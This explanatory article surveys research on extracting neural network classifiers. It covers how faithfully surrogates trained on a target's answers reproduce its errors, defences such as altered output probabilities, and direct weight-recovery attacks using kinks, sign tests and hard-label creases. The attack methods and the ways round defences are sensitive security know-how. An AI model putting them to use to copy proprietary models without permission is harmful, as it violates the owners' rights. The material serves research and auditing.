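| Explanation | Inputs whose answers need explaining | Same label, ideally for the same reasons | Necessary wherever the model is wrong |
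| Replacement | Future inputs to the system | Whatever other systems read (label, score or number) | Necessary if something compensates for them, otherwise usually unwanted |

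## Why training on the target's answers misses many of its errors

Training a surrogate on the target's answers rarely reproduces all of the target's errors, which is a problem for anyone who needs those errors, such as an auditor. The CIFAR-10 surrogate that Jagielski and colleagues trained with 4,000 queries had at most about 58% of its target's errors. The collected answers leave much of the target's behaviour undetermined. Training is also partly random, and it often stops before the surrogate matches even the collected answers.

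### Gaps between the queries

In the threshold example, the true label changes at 0.50 and the target switches at 0.60. Suppose a copier queries the eleven inputs 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. The target answers 0 for inputs up to 0.5 and 1 from 0.6. A surrogate that switches anywhere between 0.5 and 0.6 fits all eleven answers, but all of the target's errors lie in that gap. The surrogate inherits almost none of them if it switches just above 0.5, and half of them if training puts the boundary midway, at 0.55.

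When the input is a single number, the copier can keep halving the gap, and ten more queries would locate the threshold to within about 0.0001. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, and the boundary can bend along any of them, so no practical number of queries will locate it everywhere.

Querying the target on its own training images makes the problem worse. A large network usually gets nearly all of those images right, so its answers are almost the same as the true labels and the surrogate has few errors to learn from. Jagielski and colleagues' copier queried the CIFAR-10 target on the target's training images, and the surrogate trained on its own guesses for the other 46,000 or more images. This setup probably explains why further queries made the surrogate right more often, with no sign that it inherited more errors on balance. The guesses weren't the main cause of the missed errors,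 though, because a surrogate trained only on the 4,000 queried images reached 86.51% accuracy and 87.37% fidelity, which puts its inheritance rate at 20 to 60%, about the same as with the guesses.

To test the effect of reusing the teacher's training data, Stanton and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 training images in half and trained teachers on one half. They then trained students on the teachers' answers to one half, the other, or both. Students trained on the half their teacher had not been trained on agreed with it more often on test images but were less accurate. This would happen if teachers made more errors on unfamiliar images and students learned those errors. Agreement never exceeded about 85%, even for students trained on both halves.

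Many classifiers are too confident for their probabilities to show how close an input is to the decision boundary. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) found that, for the median image, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave all the classes below its top label a combined probability of less than one in a million. A surrogate trained on the full probabilities reached 81.44% accuracy, and one trained on labels alone reached 81.55%.

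In their ImageNet experiment, Jagielski and colleagues trained a control network on the dataset's own labels for 1.3 million images, without querying the target. Its top-five fidelity was 95.11%. The same kind of network trained on the target's answers to those images scored 96.24%, so querying the target raised fidelity by only 1.13 percentage points.

Stanton and colleagues found that more queries on more varied inputs helped slightly. In the CIFAR-100 experiment described earlier, adding artificial pictures made students agree more often with a teacher of the same design but lowered the students' accuracy. Even with 50,000 of these pictures, agreement on test images stayed below 80%. When the teacher combined three networks and was much more accurate than the student, the extra pictures raised both agreement and accuracy.

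Stanton and colleagues also altered the training pictures in various ways, using a teacher that combined five networks. Ordinary crops and flips gave 84.5% agreement at a temperature of 4. Blending pairs of pictures worked best, at 86%, while random noise and unrelated pictures lowered agreement. Students of a different teacher often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own students did. Stanton and colleagues concluded that a shortage of answers was probably not the main obstacle. The student's size was not the main obstacle either, since students with exactly the teacher's design also failed to match it.

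### Randomness in training

A developer normally starts a network's weights at random values and feeds it the training examples in random order. Two runs on the same data therefore produce different networks, and the target is the result of one such run. Suppose that, for an ambiguous picture, 70% of runs produce a network that answers "cat" and 30% produce one that answers "fox". Unless the copier's queries reveal how the target answers that picture, the surrogate is just the result of another run, and it matches the target with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. A copier who trained many surrogates and took the majority answer would always get "cat", which matches 70% of possible targets but never matches a target that answers "fox".

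Pape and colleagues may have gained so little by combining networks because averaging reduces the randomness of the surrogates but not that of the target. With some of their methods, the networks' predictions also became more alike during training, which left very little variety to average. Only combinations of networks with different designs kept clearly varied predictions.

Jagielski and colleagues measured the effect of randomness on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. Their copier knew the target's exact training method and training images. They controlled two random seeds, numbers that fix a program's random choices. One seed set the initial weights and the other set the order of the training examples. They repeated each run ten times and measured agreement between the copy and the target on three kinds of input. One kind, adversarial inputs, consisted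 of test images altered to fool the target, with no pixel changed by more than 25/255.

| Inputs | Different seeds | Same initial weights | Same order of examples | Both the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test images | 93.4% | 93.1% | 93.2% | 93.7% |
| Adversarial images | 67.1% | 65.3% | 65.4% | 73.6% |
| Uniformly random pixels | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% | 65.7% |

Fixing both seeds left agreement on test images almost unchanged but raised it by about six points on the other inputs. Fixing only one didn't help. Even with both fixed, agreement on test images stayed below 94%. Jagielski and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to the graphics processors, whose arithmetic can vary slightly between runs. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so a tiny difference can grow.

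The networks were right on about 90% of test images. Two such networks with unrelated errors would agree on about 81%, so a fidelity of 93.4% is well above chance. But if target and surrogate are both 90% accurate, that fidelity implies an inheritance rate between 34% and 67%. The surrogate misses at least a third of the target's errors, despite having learned from the same images.

Jagielski and colleagues describe these figures both as agreement among the ten models and as fidelity. When two surrogates give different answers, at most one can match the target. If the 93.4% is agreement among surrogates, their average fidelity can be at most 96.7%, a looser limit than the paper's own 93.4%.

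The easiest test images to match were the most typical of their class. Classifiers tend to make their errors on atypical images, where small differences between training runs can change the answer. So the target's errors are among its hardest answers to reproduce.

Other researchers have found that starting from the target's initial weights hardly helps. On CIFAR-100, Stanton and colleagues' student models agreed with their teacher on 77.1% of test images when they started from the teacher's initial weights, and on 77.2% when they started from other random weights. Xiao, Hu and colleagues, in *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning*, gave an existing extraction method a CIFAR classifier's architecture, initial weights, training images and training settings, but the surrogate's fidelity was still only 94.25%.

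### Training that stops short of a match

A surrogate that doesn't match the target on the copier's own queries is unlikely to match it on other inputs. Stanton and colleagues tested how well a student network matches its teacher on the pictures it trains on, using CIFAR-100. Both networks had the same 20-layer design, so the student would have matched perfectly if it had learned the teacher's weights. After 300 passes through the training pictures, the student agreed with the teacher on 78.95% of them. After 5,000 passes, far more than developers normally use, it agreed on 83.3%. Switching to another common training algorithm lowered agreement.

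They then moved the student's starting point towards the teacher's final weights:

starting weights = *λ* × teacher's final weights + (1 − *λ*) × random weights

With *λ* at 0.25 or less, the student settled on a different solution and disagreed with the teacher on many pictures. At 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Training can evidently make a student match the teacher if it starts close to the teacher's weights, but not if it starts from ordinary random ones. A copier doesn't have the target's weights to start from, although one who has recovered most of them directly can use training to repair the rest.

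The more varied the training pictures, the harder it is for a student to match its teacher on them. With ordinary crops and flips, a 56-layer student agreed with its teacher on almost all the training pictures. When the researchers added 50,000 artificial pictures, agreement on the enlarged set fell to 95%. When they instead rotated the pictures, turned them upside down and changed their colours, it fell to 60%. Yet these changes gave better agreement on test images than some milder ones. The copier therefore faces a trade-off, because queries that cover more of the input space are also harder for the student to fit. This trade-off was much less severe for the handwritten digits described earlier, where students of a very small network agreed with it on over 99% of test pictures.

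### What averages cannot reveal

There is also a theoretical reason to expect training to struggle. Das and colleagues proved a theorem about statistical-query learners, which work only from noisy averages over many examples. Jagielski and colleagues, who state the theorem informally, count gradient descent among these learners. Each step of gradient descent averages over a batch of examples to decide how to change the weights.

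The theorem concerns networks with random weights that take *d* inputs of 0 or 1 and return 0 or 1. A statistical-query learner needs exp(O(*h*)) samples to learn such a network with *h* layers, so the number grows exponentially with depth. If each added layer doubled the number, a 40-layer network would need about a billion times as many samples as a 10-layer one.

A simpler function, the parity of a secret set of input positions, shows how averages can hide information. Its label is 1 if an odd number of those positions contain a 1. On random inputs, the label is uncorrelated with the parity of any other set of positions. With *d* input positions there are 2*ᵈ* possible sets, and a learner that gets only averages gets no hint of the secret set until it tries that set. A copier who reads individual answers needs only *d* queries. Each query has a 1 in a single position, and the answer is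 1 if that position belongs to the set. Direct recovery avoids the theorem in the same way, because it compares individual answers.

The theorem may not apply to the networks that people want to copy, because their weights aren't random. The target's developer found its weights by gradient descent on a limited number of examples, so gradient descent can evidently learn something close to the target on natural data. But those examples do little to determine the target's answers to other inputs, which may depend largely on its random initial weights. The Fashion-MNIST results are consistent with this, since agreement was far lower on random pixels than on test images. They don't confirm the theorem, because the experiment didn't vary the network's depth.

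### When the copier has less data than the developer

Stanton and colleagues' result that higher fidelity can lower accuracy comes from students with at least as much data as their teacher. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, gave students less. They trained pairs of students with the same design on a fraction of the teacher's data. One student in each pair learned from the true labels and the other from the teacher's probabilities. The results for CIFAR-100 were:

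| Share of the teacher's data | Accuracy with true labels | Gain from the teacher's probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 12.44% | 9.77 points |
| 10% | 35.36% | 25.46 points |
| 20% | 53.21% | 16.72 points |
| 40% | 65.66% | 8.75 points |
| 100% | 74.42% | 2.12 points |

They also compared how often each student in a pair agreed with the teacher. Across datasets and fractions, the more distillation raised agreement, the more it raised accuracy. Agreement never reached 100%.

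This is compatible with Stanton and colleagues' result. A student with little data is far less accurate than its teacher, so most of their disagreements are the student's own errors, and removing those raises both fidelity and accuracy. With plenty of data, the student makes fewer errors of its own, so matching the teacher more closely may mainly replace its correct answers with the teacher's errors.

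The correlation doesn't show that students inherited more errors, because greater accuracy by itself raises agreement. With 10% of the data, distillation raised the student's accuracy from about 35% to about 61%. If the teacher was right on 74% of test images, that gain alone raised the highest possible agreement from 61% to 86%.

Probabilities helped these students much more than labels alone, especially when data was scarce. Ullah and Khojasteh found no such advantage, but their copier used the whole training set and a temperature of 1. When they flattened the target's probabilities with a temperature of 4, the CIFAR-100 surrogate's accuracy rose by 4.7 points. A copier who receives precise probabilities can flatten them without the owner's help.

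### Surrogates that match the target but not each other

Two surrogates that each have 95% fidelity can disagree with each other on up to 10% of people if their mismatches with the target fall on different people. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when models with similar overall scores give different answers for the same person.

Baltz and colleagues measured it in the variants they had made by switching off some of a surrogate's units. They used two measures from earlier work on multiplicity. Let *h*₀ be the extracted surrogate and *H* the set of its variants.

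- Discrepancy is the share of inputs on which the most divergent variant in *H* disagrees with *h*₀.
- Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one variant in *H* disagrees with *h*₀.

For example, suppose three variants each change the predictions for 10% of people, with no overlap between the three groups. Discrepancy is then 10% and ambiguity is 30%. Ambiguity cannot be lower than discrepancy, because everyone whose prediction changes under the most divergent variant also counts towards ambiguity.

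For the census data, with at most 3% of units switched off, the results across both extraction methods were:

| Task | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 0.20–0.74 | 8–10% |
| Employment | 0.28–0.65 | 3.8–5% |
| Moving house | 0.40–1.00 | Close to 0% |

The last row shows why ambiguity must be interpreted carefully. Adding a variant can only raise ambiguity or leave it unchanged, and each set contained 5,000 variants. If each variant changed the predictions for a random 0.1% of people, discrepancy would be only slightly above 0.1%, but ambiguity would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. With 500 variants, ambiguity would be 39%. Discrepancy also can't fall as variants are added, but it grows much more slowly because it describes a single model, which also makes it a better guide to what a copier might end up with.

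Baltz and colleagues found the same pattern outside the census data, in surrogates of a chest X-ray classifier. Fidelity was about 96% at every setting tested, with up to 10% of units switched off. Ambiguity ranged from about 30% to 74%, while discrepancy stayed below 4.4%.

The variants also differed in how they treated groups. Statistical parity compares how often a model predicts the positive label for white and Black people. On the income and employment tasks, the gap between these rates varied among the variants from one of the two extraction methods, as did the gap in equal opportunity. Someone auditing a lender with one such surrogate might find a disparity that another surrogate with similar fidelity wouldn't show. Income is the safest example because the paper's results list income and employment as the tasks that varied most, while its discussion lists income and moving house.

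The experiment is also limited because the researchers trained only one target per dataset and ran each extraction method once. They made the variants by switching off units in a surrogate rather than by repeating the extraction, so the variants may not resemble the surrogates a copier would get. Baltz and colleagues argue that their method explores only the neighbourhood of one surrogate and so probably understates the variety. That is possible, but switching off units also damages a network in ways that training doesn't. On the income task, one method's fidelity visibly declined as more units were switched off. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that students trained from different random starts on a teacher's answers were unusually similar internally, which suggests that repeated extractions might vary less than ordinary training runs.

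The measures also compare variants with the extracted surrogate rather than the target, so a variant that disagrees with the surrogate on some person may be the one that matches the target. A better test would repeat the whole extraction with new seeds and compare every surrogate with the target person by person.

### What makes a copy more faithful

A copier can learn more from each query by matching gradients, which measure how fast the target's output changes as each part of the input changes. Suppose the target in the threshold example computes a score that rises in a straight line and answers 1 when the score reaches zero. If a query at 0.5 returns a score of −1, the threshold could be anywhere above 0.5. If the copier also learns that the slope is 10, it can calculate that the score reaches zero at 0.6, so the threshold is 0.6.

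During training, the copier can add a penalty for any difference between the two models' gradients. Milli and colleagues designed attacks that do this, assuming that the service returns gradients. Ordinary services don't, so a copier would have to estimate the gradient by changing one input value at a time. That takes 3,073 queries for each CIFAR-10 photograph, including one for the original.

MEBooster, a method by Xiao and colleagues, estimates average gradients from the target's ordinary answers and uses them to give the surrogate better initial weights. It relies on Stein's lemma, by which the average of *f*(*x*) × *x* equals the average slope of *f* if *x* comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For *f*(*x*) = 3*x* + 1, both averages are 3. In a neural network, the average gradient is a weighted sum of the first layer's weight vectors, and MEBooster uses such sums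 to estimate the vectors. It also makes each layer of the surrogate five times wider, so that more units start out close to one of the target's. After the usual extraction, it trains the surrogate further on all the answers.

The researchers added MEBooster to three existing extraction methods. On Fashion-MNIST, where the target was right on 89.88% of test images, the surrogates' accuracy and fidelity imply these inheritance rates:

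| Method | Fidelity without MEBooster | Errors inherited | Fidelity with MEBooster | Errors inherited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DFME (artificial queries) | 58.63% | 9–55% | 94.32% | 58–79% |
| MAZE (artificial queries) | 71.47% | 12–56% | 96.50% | 69–85% |
| ActiveThief (real images) | 78.07% | 27–63% | 86.28% | 34–67% |

With MAZE, the surrogate copied at least 69% of the target's errors, up from at most 56%. Its fidelity of 96.50% is also higher than the 93.4% that Jagielski and colleagues considered the limit for a copier trained on the target's own training images. The two experiments used different set-ups, but 93.4% was evidently not a limit on training in general. It may mainly reflect what a copier can learn from images that the target already gets right. The extra fidelity took many queries, since the methods with artificial queries were allowed 10 million.

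Widening the surrogate contributed more to the gain than better initial weights did. With DFME, widening alone raised fidelity to 92.66%, while the estimated weights alone raised it to 76.42%. For some layers, the estimates were only about 1% closer to the target's weights than random ones. The original surrogates were also only 58 to 75% accurate, so MEBooster had many ordinary errors to remove.

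### What makes it less faithful

An owner can make training less effective by altering the target or its answers. Xiao and colleagues propose training the target to have larger weights, and report that this lowered surrogates' fidelity by up to 58.81%.

Ullah and Khojasteh's defence, ADS-C, changes only the probabilities the service returns. The owner keeps a small model as a stand-in for a copier's surrogate. For each input, the service uses this model to estimate which classes would mislead a surrogate if they were given more probability. It then shifts probability towards those classes, but stops before the top label changes. For the cat picture, the probabilities of cat, fox and dog might change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.47, 0.10 and 0.43. A user who reads only the label still gets "cat", but a surrogate trained on these numbers learns that the picture looks almost as much like a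 dog as a cat.

At the strongest ADS-C setting tested, agreement between surrogate and target fell from 0.49 to 0.31 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.83 to 0.52 on CIFAR-10. The surrogates' accuracy fell by almost as much, 17.4 and 29.6 percentage points respectively. The lower agreement therefore came mostly from new errors, and there is little sign that ADS-C specifically prevented surrogates from inheriting the target's errors.

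A copier can avoid the defence by training on labels alone, since ADS-C never changes the top label. On CIFAR-100, a surrogate trained this way reached 47.01% accuracy, compared with 47.34% for one trained on unaltered probabilities. Ullah and Khojasteh tested only small images and leave open whether a copier could estimate and undo the alterations. The defence also alters the probabilities for honest customers who rely on them, for instance to judge how risky a decision is.

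## Agreement on every input: recovering the function itself

A copier who computes the target's weights directly, instead of training on its answers, can sometimes get a surrogate with all of the target's errors. This works for small networks, but two theorems show why it can't work for every network.

### Networks that defeat any copier

Jagielski and colleagues proved that some networks take on the order of *pᵏ* queries to extract, even if the service returns logits. Here *p* is the number of values each input feature can take (256 for an 8-bit pixel), and *k* is the number of features the network uses. Their proof uses a network that returns zero except inside one small box in the input space.

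Three ReLU units are enough to pick out an interval of one feature. If the interval runs from *a* to *b* and its midpoint is *m*, the function

ReLU(*x* − *a*) − 2·ReLU(*x* − *m*) + ReLU(*x* − *b*)

has the shape of a tent. It is zero up to *a*, rises to a peak at *m*, falls back to zero at *b* and stays there. The network makes a tent of height 1 for each of the *k* features, adds them up, subtracts *k* − 1 and applies a final ReLU. The result is positive only if all *k* features are inside their intervals, because the other *k* − 1 tents can't add up to more than *k* − 1. (The published proof makes the tents half as high, which would leave the output at zero everywhere for *k* of 2 or more, but this is easy to correct.)

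Dividing the range of each of *k* features into *p* intervals gives *pᵏ* boxes. Suppose a copier knows everything about the network except which box gives a nonzero output. Each query that returns zero rules out only one box, so in the worst case the copier has to try practically all of them. With ten 8-bit features there are 256¹⁰ (about 10²⁴) boxes, although the network has only 31 ReLU units.

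This limits functional equivalence, not fidelity. A surrogate that always returns zero differs from such a target only inside the box, which contains one in 10²⁴ uniform inputs. The difference matters only to someone whose inputs fall in the box, for instance because the owner deliberately placed it where they would.

The second theorem is about deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent when the weights of both are known. Jagielski and colleagues proved that this is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The proof converts subset sum, the problem of deciding whether any subset of a list of numbers adds up to a given total, into a question about networks. Suppose the numbers are 3, 7, 12 and 20 and the total is 22. One network always returns zero. The other takes four inputs that are each 0 or 1, multiplies them by the four numbers, adds the results and applies a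 narrow tent function, which is non-zero only close to 22. Since 3 + 7 + 12 = 22, the second network returns a non-zero value for the input (1, 1, 1, 0), and the networks differ. If the total were 21, which no subset reaches, they would be equivalent. A general test of equivalence would therefore solve every subset-sum problem, including those with 100 numbers and about 10³⁰ subsets.

Both theorems are about the worst case, and their proofs use networks designed to be difficult. They leave open whether a copier can recover an ordinary trained classifier. They also don't rule out an owner recognising a good copy. If the copy's weights match the target's after reordering and rescaling the units, the owner knows that the two models compute the same function without testing any inputs.

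The box stays hidden because the final ReLU sets the output to zero everywhere outside it. A network with one hidden layer and a plain weighted sum at the end can't confine its response to a box in several dimensions, because each hidden unit switches on or off along a hyperplane that extends across the whole input space. A long enough straight line in almost any direction will cross that hyperplane.

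### Recovering a network with one hidden layer

Jagielski and colleagues' method has four steps. The first two are easy to follow on the one-unit network from earlier, which computes 2·ReLU(3*x* − 6).

The copier moves along a straight line through the input space and looks for kinks, the points where the slope of the output changes. With one input, that line is the *x*-axis. Two queries close together at *x* = 5 give an output of 18 and a slope of 6, and two at *x* = 0 give an output of 0 and a slope of 0. Each pair defines a straight line, and if there is exactly one kink in between, it must be where the two lines meet, at *x* = 2. A fifth query at *x* = 2 returns 0, as predicted, so the kink is there.

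If a second unit adds ReLU(*x* − 4) to the output, the two lines meet at about 2.29, where the copier expects 0 but gets 1.71. The copier concludes that there is more than one kink, splits the interval and tries again. An ordinary binary search needs another query for every extra binary digit of precision, whereas this method finds a kink to more than 20 binary digits with a small, fixed number of queries.

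The copier gets the weights from the change in slope. At *x* = 2 the slope changes by 6, which is the unit's incoming weight (3) times its outgoing weight (2). The copier can't separate the two factors but doesn't need to, since rescaling a unit leaves the function unchanged. If the copier sets the incoming weight to 1, the outgoing weight becomes 6, and 6·ReLU(*x* − 2) is the same function as the target.

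With more inputs, the copier compares the changes in slope along each of them. If the target computes 2·ReLU(3*x* − 4*y* − 6), the slope changes by 6 along *x* and by 8 along *y*, so the sizes of the weights are in the ratio 3 to 4. The copier can't tell from these changes whether the weights have the same sign, so it also moves along both inputs at once. Weights with the same sign would change the slope by 14, but here it changes by 2, so the signs are opposite.

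The copier must find which side of its kink each hidden unit is active on, because ReLU(3*x* − 4*y* − 6) and ReLU(−3*x* + 4*y* + 6) have their kinks in the same place but switch on at opposite sides. For a single unit, one query on each side is enough to tell them apart. In a larger network, other units may change at the same time and obscure the result. The copier therefore looks for an input at which every hidden unit is exactly at its kink, and then for a direction that affects only one unit. The output changes only when the input moves along that direction toward the unit's active side. Such inputs and directions exist if the network has more inputs than hidden units and no unit's weights are a linear combination of the others'.

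**The copier solves for the last layer.** It can now calculate what each hidden unit outputs for any input. The logits are weighted sums of these outputs, so the remaining weights follow from a set of linear equations. The answers collected in the first step are enough to solve them.

The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of weights. Jagielski and colleagues attacked handwritten-digit classifiers of several sizes and needed about 12 queries per parameter at each size. They trained five networks of each size and compared each copy with its target on 10,000 test images. The last column below gives the earlier bound on inherited errors, calculated from the best fidelity in each row.

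| Parameters | Target's accuracy | Queries | Fidelity | Fidelity after repair by training | Errors inherited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12,500 | 94.3% | 150,000 | 100% | – | 100% |
| 25,000 | 95.6% | 300,000 | 100% | – | 100% |
| 50,000 | 97.2% | 600,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 97.7% | 1.2 million | 99.98% | 100% | 100% |
| 200,000 | 98.0% | 2.4 million | – | 99.95% | At least 97% |
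| 400,000 | 98.3% | 4.8 million | – | 99.31% | At least 59% |

Even before repair, the copy of the 100,000-parameter network disagreed with its target on only two test images. The target misclassified about 230, so the copy inherited at least 228 of those errors, or 99%. The CIFAR-10 surrogate made by training inherited at most about 58% of its target's errors.

The recovered weights are better evidence of functional equivalence than perfect agreement on 10,000 images, which doesn't prove it. Jagielski and colleagues compared the recovered hidden-layer weights with the target's and found that they were correct to 23 binary digits on average.

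Networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs were just as easy to copy, because how well the method works depends on the number of parameters, not the task. But networks with a single hidden layer classify photographs poorly. One with 196,000 parameters was right on only 40.3% of test images.

### Repairing small errors by training

The repair is needed because about 1 in 10,000 slope estimates is wrong. One bad weight wouldn't matter much by itself, but the copier uses the weights to work out the constant that the unit adds to its input. A wrong constant affects the unit's output on every input, and the errors spread to the last layer.

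Jagielski and colleagues kept the recovered hidden-layer weights fixed and used gradient descent to correct the constants and the last layer. Training alone can't find the target's function because it has too many free variables, but here direct recovery had already determined most of them.

How much the repair improved fidelity isn't entirely clear. In the table, fidelity at 100,000 parameters rises from 99.98% to 100%. In the paper's text, it rises from 80% to 99.75% for a network with 128 hidden units, which would have about 100,000 parameters on handwritten digits. Five attacks that average 99.98% can't include one at 80%, so the two sets of figures can't come from the same experiment.

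The approach also works only if the copier knows the architecture, can send any numbers as inputs (including values no real image would contain) and receives raw logits as 64-bit numbers. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that the usual defences, including adding noise to the answers, returning only labels and looking for suspicious patterns of queries, would stop their attack.

### Deeper networks

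With more than one hidden layer, a copier who finds a kink doesn't know which layer it came from. The inputs to a later unit are the outputs of earlier ones, so the copier can control them only indirectly. Small errors in the first layer also grow with each later layer.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov dealt with this in 2020 by recovering one layer at a time. Once the copier knows the first layer, they can calculate its outputs and treat the rest as a shorter network. The copier can usually recover only some of a unit's weights from a single kink, because ReLU has set the outputs of some units in the previous layer to zero. The copier therefore has to find several kinks of the same unit and combine the results.

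The method needed only a moderate number of queries, but finding the side of each kink on which the unit was active could take exponential time, because the copier had to try every combination for a layer. A layer of ten units has 1,024 combinations, and a layer of 256 has about 10⁷⁷. Foerster and colleagues point out that the 2020 experiments reached 100,480 parameters with one hidden layer but only 4,020 with two or three, and that the deeper networks had been trained only on random data.

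In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced this search with a test called the neuron wiggle. The copier starts at a unit's kink and changes the input slightly in the direction that affects that unit most. The output should change more on the side where the unit is on. Other units can drown out the effect, so the copier repeats the test at many kinks and takes a majority vote. The researchers tried this on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units, about 1.2 million parameters, and found nearly all the signs. But they assumed the copier already knew the size of every weight, so they didn't recover the network from its answers alone.

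Foerster and colleagues combined the two parts and extracted a digit classifier with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters in 98 minutes. Repeating the sign test more than about 15 to 25 times hardly helped, because some units lie so close to others that no small change isolates them. Correct signs typically received more than 75% of the votes, while incorrect ones averaged 64%, so they suggested trying both signs for units with low vote shares. They found that recovering the signs was no longer the slow part. On a network with eight hidden layers of 16 units, their attack had recovered only 6 units of the fourth layer after 36 hours, even with the first three layers given.

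Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, found two reasons for this failure. First, a kink may provide too little information. If only two units in the first layer are on there, everything further along can vary in only two independent ways, so the copier can't solve for three unknown weights. In the fourth layer of one network, only about 6% of the kinks gave a unique solution. The researchers combined the incomplete solutions from pairs of kinks, which made at least 90% of the kinks usable. Second, several kinks from a deeper layer can look consistent with each other and be mistaken for a unit of the layer under attack. The researchers filter most of these out, for example by checking whether the kink bends where no recovered unit would make it bend.

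With these changes, they recovered two networks with eight hidden layers of eight units, using only the networks' raw outputs. Recovering the larger, with about 25,000 parameters, took about 930 million queries and 19.5 hours on a desktop processor. Recovering the smaller, with about 6,800 parameters, took about 300 million queries. Both required roughly 40,000 queries per parameter, compared with 12 for a network with one hidden layer. On a third network, with 16 units per layer, the attack failed at the seventh layer, mainly because rounding errors accumulated.

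### Equivalence with a tolerance

None of these copies is exactly equivalent to its target, so the researchers measure success by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov's (*ε*, *δ*) definition, which requires the two models' outputs to be within *ε* of each other on all but a share *δ* of a stated set of inputs. This is weaker than functional equivalence. The tolerance *ε* allows for rounding. The exception *δ* is more serious, because the models can differ by any amount on that share of the inputs. It also makes the goal depend on a chosen set of inputs, as fidelity does.

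Liu and colleagues measured the error relative to the size of the target's output. Their copy of the larger network was within 0.036% of the target on 74% of inputs, and their copy of the smaller one was within 0.003% on 75%. The inputs came from a box in which every pixel value can be anything from −1,000 to 1,000. If real pixel values run from 0 to 1, all images of handwritten digits lie within 1/2,000⁷⁸⁴ of the box's volume. A copy that matches the target on 75% of the box could therefore match it on anywhere from none to all of those images. The paper doesn't report agreement on test images, so its results don't show how faithful the copies would be in normal use.

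The share of weights recovered is a poor measure of success. The attack on the larger network found 99.9% of the weights that can affect the network's output within the box, but one weight it missed, in the fourth layer, affected the output on 23% of inputs. Most of the weights counted are in the first layer, where each of the eight units has 3,072 incoming weights, while a later unit has only eight.

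More queries don't always help. Some weights matter only when two particular units are both on, but the second unit has no kinks in the region where the first is on, so the copier never observes their joint effect. In a test that gave the copier the correct earlier layers, Liu and colleagues doubled the number of kinks they collected for the smaller network, but the share of the box on which no missing weight mattered rose only from 74.1% to 74.8%. In the network with 16 units per layer, which had no such weights, the share rose from 71.4% to 79.5%.

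### From raw outputs to labels

A real service is unlikely to return raw logits. In *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) extended direct recovery to services that return only the probabilities of the top few classes. They also studied PReLU units, which multiply negative values by a slope learned for each unit instead of replacing them with zero. Some of the earlier sign tests fail on these units because the output changes on both sides of a kink. But the ratio of the two rates of change gives the slope. If the one-unit example used PReLU with a slope of 0.25, its output would rise by 6 per unit of *x* above the kink and by 1.5 below it. Because the researchers assume slopes between 0 and 1, the flatter side must be the negative one.

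They tested the attack on networks trained on random data and on handwritten digits. It took polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as some fixed power of the network's size rather than exponentially. They also report that all attacks that use changes in slope, including those on ReLU networks, fail on highly expansive networks, whose layers get much wider from one to the next.

If a service returns only labels, the copier can't measure slopes but can still find the decision boundary. With three inputs, the boundary is a surface that is flat except for creases where a hidden unit switches on or off. All the creases caused by one first-layer unit lie in a single plane, so any two that aren't parallel determine it. The tilt of the plane gives the ratios of the unit's weights. To find a crease, the copier can locate a point on the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between two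 inputs with different labels, then follow the surface until it reaches a crease. Once the first layer is known, the same method works on the second.

The first label-only attack, in 2024, needed exponential time. In 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues presented one based on these creases and claimed that it needs only polynomial time and a polynomial number of queries.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) dispute that claim in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* A unit produces a crease only where it switches, and the attack assumes that the copier can find such places for every unit. The researchers trained networks with 20 layers of 256 units on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing, then measured how often each unit was on for random inputs. For the units that switched most rarely in each layer, the probability of switching fell exponentially with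 depth. The number of creases a copier finds for a unit is proportional to that probability, so a unit that switches ten times less often takes about ten times as many queries to find.

A copier can leave out units that are almost always off with little harm, but a unit that is almost always on contributes to the next layer on nearly every input. When Ito and colleagues left one such unit out of the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth, the estimated weights were slightly wrong, and collecting more creases reduced the error only up to a point. Since each layer depends on the one before, an error like this can stop the attack.

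This is good evidence against the assumption, but the claim of exponential growth rests on experiments, not a proof. The experiments used one network design, one training method and normally distributed random inputs. A copier might find rare switches sooner by choosing inputs more cleverly. Liu and colleagues, whose attack uses raw outputs, see less of a problem. They argue that a unit that is always on within the chosen set of inputs adds a fixed linear function, which the copier can absorb when solving for the last layer.

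Ito and colleagues also offer a way around the problem, which they call cross-layer extraction. It works out the effect of an always-on unit from the creases of units in the next layer, which are easier to find. The resulting copy treats the unit as permanently on, so it matches the target whenever the unit is on. Matching the target on the rare inputs that switch the unit off may still take exponentially many queries. An ordinary trained network seems to contain a milder version of the hidden box, and a copier can reach very high fidelity on random inputs without finding it.

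In the 2025 attack, the copier also has to work out which of the collected creases belong to the same unit. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues admitted that their demonstration ignored the time this would take, since comparing a million creases with each other would require weeks of computing. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimate the direction of a unit's weights from each crease and group the creases whose directions nearly match. This took about a minute for 2,000 creases, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the earlier method.

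They tried the faster methods on a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 64 units. From labels alone, they recovered the weights of the first two layers up to sign, and those of 26 units in the third. The third layer took about 4.9 billion queries.

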